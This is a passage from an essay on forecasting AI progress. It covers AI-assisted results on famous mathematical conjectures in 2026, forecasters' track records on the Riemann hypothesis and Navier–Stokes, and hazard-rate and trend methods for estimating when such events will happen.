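Cotra's probabilities implied four easier successes and one harder one by December, and those totals were broadly consistent with that, with more than four months left. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Progress varied a lot by area, with mathematics well ahead of her expectations and event planning roughly on track. She noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

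### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest test of event forecasts about AI, because a famous problem is either open or solved and computers can check many of the proofs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reported in April that models had solved more than half the problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions, with varying amounts of human help. Much larger results soon followed:

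- In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.
- In July Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra.
- On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations for smoothly flowing fluids can break down.
- On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.
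- On 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve.
- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Like Navier–Stokes, it is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, and independent groups confirmed it within a day.

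Forecasters had expected the Millennium problems to take much longer to solve. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, the median date for solving the next one was September 2031 as of November 2025. The Navier–Stokes solution came five years before that date. On a separate question about Navier–Stokes (Metaculus, 2021), the median date for the answer that OpenAI's system proved was 2081 in October 2025, 11 months before the proof. Only 12 people had forecast it, so 2081 hardly represents expert opinion.

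There are more dated forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis. Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028* shows what 16 traders thought in February 2026, and Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, collected several others:

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Matt Schwartz and the mathematician Daniel Litt | Even-odds bet on a proof by the end of 2026 |
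| November 2025 | Metaculus | Median of 2059 |
| February 2026 | Manifold | 25% chance of a peer-reviewed proof by 2028 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s |
| October 2026 | The mathematician Terence Tao | "maybe 2050" |
| November 2026, just before the proof | Metaculus | About 2035 |

The Metaculus forecast moved about 24 years closer in one year and was still nine years too late. If forecasters were using all the available evidence, they would revise their dates in both directions. A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they were reacting too slowly. However, Mowshowitz notes that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the site's median probably lagged behind what they believed.

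Schwartz, who won the bet, and the Manifold traders did better. The traders put most of their 25% on a collaboration between people and AI, which is how Alpöge described his work. But good forecasts are easy to find after the event. Mowshowitz also credits a story posted on 20 July 2026 in which the Riemann hypothesis is solved on 21 November, the day the checkers confirmed the proof. In the same story, AI overturns one of the basic theorems of computer science the following February. With enough such stories online, one was likely to contain the right date.

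Companies' own statements were informative too. Early in 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, and later press reports suggested he meant Navier–Stokes. A rival solved it about 20 months later. Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked a panel of experts and superforecasters whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030, and both groups gave a median of about 20%. In FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave 40%, mainly because of Hassabis's statement. Developers know what their unreleased systems can do, but they have reasons to exaggerate, and the repeated delays of extreme-ultraviolet lithography show how wrong insiders can be.

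Trends in AI capability implied that AI would solve harder problems, but not which ones or when. Nobody can say how many hours a skilled person needs to solve a problem that no one has solved, so forecasters had no particular time horizon at which to expect AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis. Nor did they know what score on the capability index would be high enough.

The order of the results was only partly predictable. Less famous problems generally came first, as expected if fame roughly measures difficulty. But a problem's fame reflects how long people have failed to solve it with the methods they know, and other methods may be easier for a computer. Whether a conjecture is proved or disproved can also be a surprise. Computer scientists had long assumed that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* notes, so someone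 who correctly predicted that AI would settle it in 2026 would probably have expected a proof rather than a disproof.

In the summer of 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself. The best warning of a full proof came on 6 October, with the proof of a related result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Many experts still did not expect the full proof, which followed 45 days later. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating calls the first result a colossal shock and the second "several orders of magnitude more shocking". Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another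 Millennium problem by the end of the year.

Several groups were also working towards the same results. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were working on their own solution to Navier–Stokes when OpenAI published its proof. On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another mathematician announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had drafted a 900-page proof without AI. Others are still checking Masullo's proof. These cases resemble the simultaneous inventions that Ogburn listed.

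### Hazard rates for mathematical conjectures

When an event has no useful trend, a forecaster can estimate its hazard rate (the yearly chance that it happens, if it has not already) from past cases of the same kind. Bergal's AI Impacts study *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* used the dates when conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia were proposed and resolved.

Many of the conjectures were still open when the study ended in 2020. Leaving those out would make conjectures seem to fall too quickly, so the study used a method called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each conjecture for as long as anyone has observed it. Suppose there are ten conjectures:

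1. Mathematicians solve two of them within 50 years, so the estimated share still open at 50 years is 8/10, or 80%.
2. Three others are only 60 years old and still open. They leave the calculation at that point, because nobody knows what will happen to them later.
3. Mathematicians solve one of the remaining five after 80 years. The estimated share still open falls to 80% × 4/5, or 64%.

In the real data, the share still open followed an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. An exponential curve has a constant hazard rate, in this case:

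yearly chance = 1 − 2^(−1/117) = 0.6%

If a conjecture has the same chance of being settled each year, an old one is no more "due" than a new one, as with advances in electronic components. The average wait is about 169 years, which is only coincidentally close to the 167 years that the Riemann hypothesis has been open. The same model gives a one in four chance that a conjecture will be settled within its first 50 years.

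This estimate has several biases, as Bergal acknowledges. People may remember an old conjecture mainly because someone solved it, which would make the half-life too short. They may also pay more attention to especially hard conjectures, which would make it too long. Still, the estimate fits well with the seven Millennium problems, which the Clay Mathematics Institute announced in 2000. A half-life of 117 years implies that mathematicians would solve about one of them by the end of 2025, and they solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

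### When the solver changes

A hazard rate for conjectures depends on both the difficulty of the problems and the abilities of the people trying to solve them. The half-life of 117 years comes from centuries in which people did nearly all of that work. If AI made 100 times as many useful attempts each year, each with the same chance of success as before, the yearly chance of solving a given conjecture would rise from 0.6% to about 45%, with no change in the problem. The increase would be much smaller if many attempts failed for the same reason.

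Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in a 40-day window at 0.05%, and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. The half-life of 117 years gives 0.06% for 40 days, so Claude's answer would have been sensible for most of the past two centuries. But by late 2026 there had been months of evidence that the old rate no longer applied, and the forecast did not account for it.

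Forecasters can measure how strong that evidence was. By early December, two of the six remaining Millennium problems had fallen in 2026. (OpenAI also says it has proved part of a third, on Yang–Mills theory, but has not released the proof.) This table shows the chance of exactly two solutions in a year under three possible rates, assuming that the problems are independent:

| Yearly chance per problem | Chance of exactly two solutions | Belief before 2026 | Belief afterwards |
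|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.05% | 90% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 23% |
| 30% | 32% | 5% | 75% |

The beliefs before 2026 are only an example. Each figure in the last column is the belief before 2026 multiplied by the chance in the second column, then divided by the total of the three products. Someone who began the year 90% sure of the old rate should now be almost certain that it is wrong. The evidence about the new rate is much weaker, since two solutions are only about three times as likely at 30% a year as at 10%.

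Averaging over the three rates gives each of the four remaining problems about a 25% chance of being solved in the next year. AI may have solved the easier problems first, which would make this estimate too high, while better models would make it too low. The problems are also not independent, because the same improvement in AI could solve several of them. A forecaster should therefore treat the estimate as a starting point and revise it after each new success and each year without one.

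Hazard rates are also useful for checking forecasts that cover several dates. Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would help solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. If AI had not done so by the end of 2027, his figures imply a chance of about 15% a year until 2030 and then 10% a year. The lower rate after 2030 could be reasonable even though AI improves, because a lack of success by then would suggest that the problems were harder, or the models weaker, than he had thought.

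The same check raises doubts about some market prices. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. After the Riemann proof, the chance on prediction markets that someone would settle it before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. The chance for the 37 days left in 2026 was 16%, equivalent to 82% over a full year. But if the chance by the end of 2027 was only a little over 50%, the chance during 2027 was about 40%, assuming the problem was still unsettled when the year began. Traders would need a reason to think a solution was so much more likely in those 37 days than in a similar period of 2027, such as a suspicion that a company was about to publish a finished proof. Mowshowitz considered the overall jump an overreaction, although he thought the earlier 5% had been too low.

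### Linking an event to a trend

A forecaster can do better than assume a constant hazard rate if a trend is approaching a known threshold. Suppose results on easier versions of a task suggest that a model needs a score of 185 on the Epoch Capabilities Index to succeed half the time. The record in November 2026 was 174. If it rises by 14 points a year, the best model will reach 185 about nine months later. If the threshold could be anywhere from 180 to 200, the wait could be anywhere from five to 22 months, even before allowing for uncertainty in the trend.

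A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad became easier to forecast after July 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard. The contest gives points for every problem, and the boundaries between medals vary within a fairly narrow range, so forecasters could see roughly how many more points AI needed. The date was still uncertain. In October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026, but that question required the AI to be open source, which made it harder to satisfy than the gold-medal result AI achieved in 2025.

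The Riemann hypothesis had no such scale. The closest equivalent was the list of related results that AI had and had not proved. That list could justify raising the hazard rate in October but not naming a date. Forecasters could not know how long the remaining steps would take, since, as Popper argued, nobody can know the content of a discovery in advance.

A forecast also has to specify what counts as the event. FRI's question relied on the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules, which require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before the institute awards a prize. Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because of those rules. He will almost certainly be right, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. The institute has not decided whether Alpöge can receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI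 era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).
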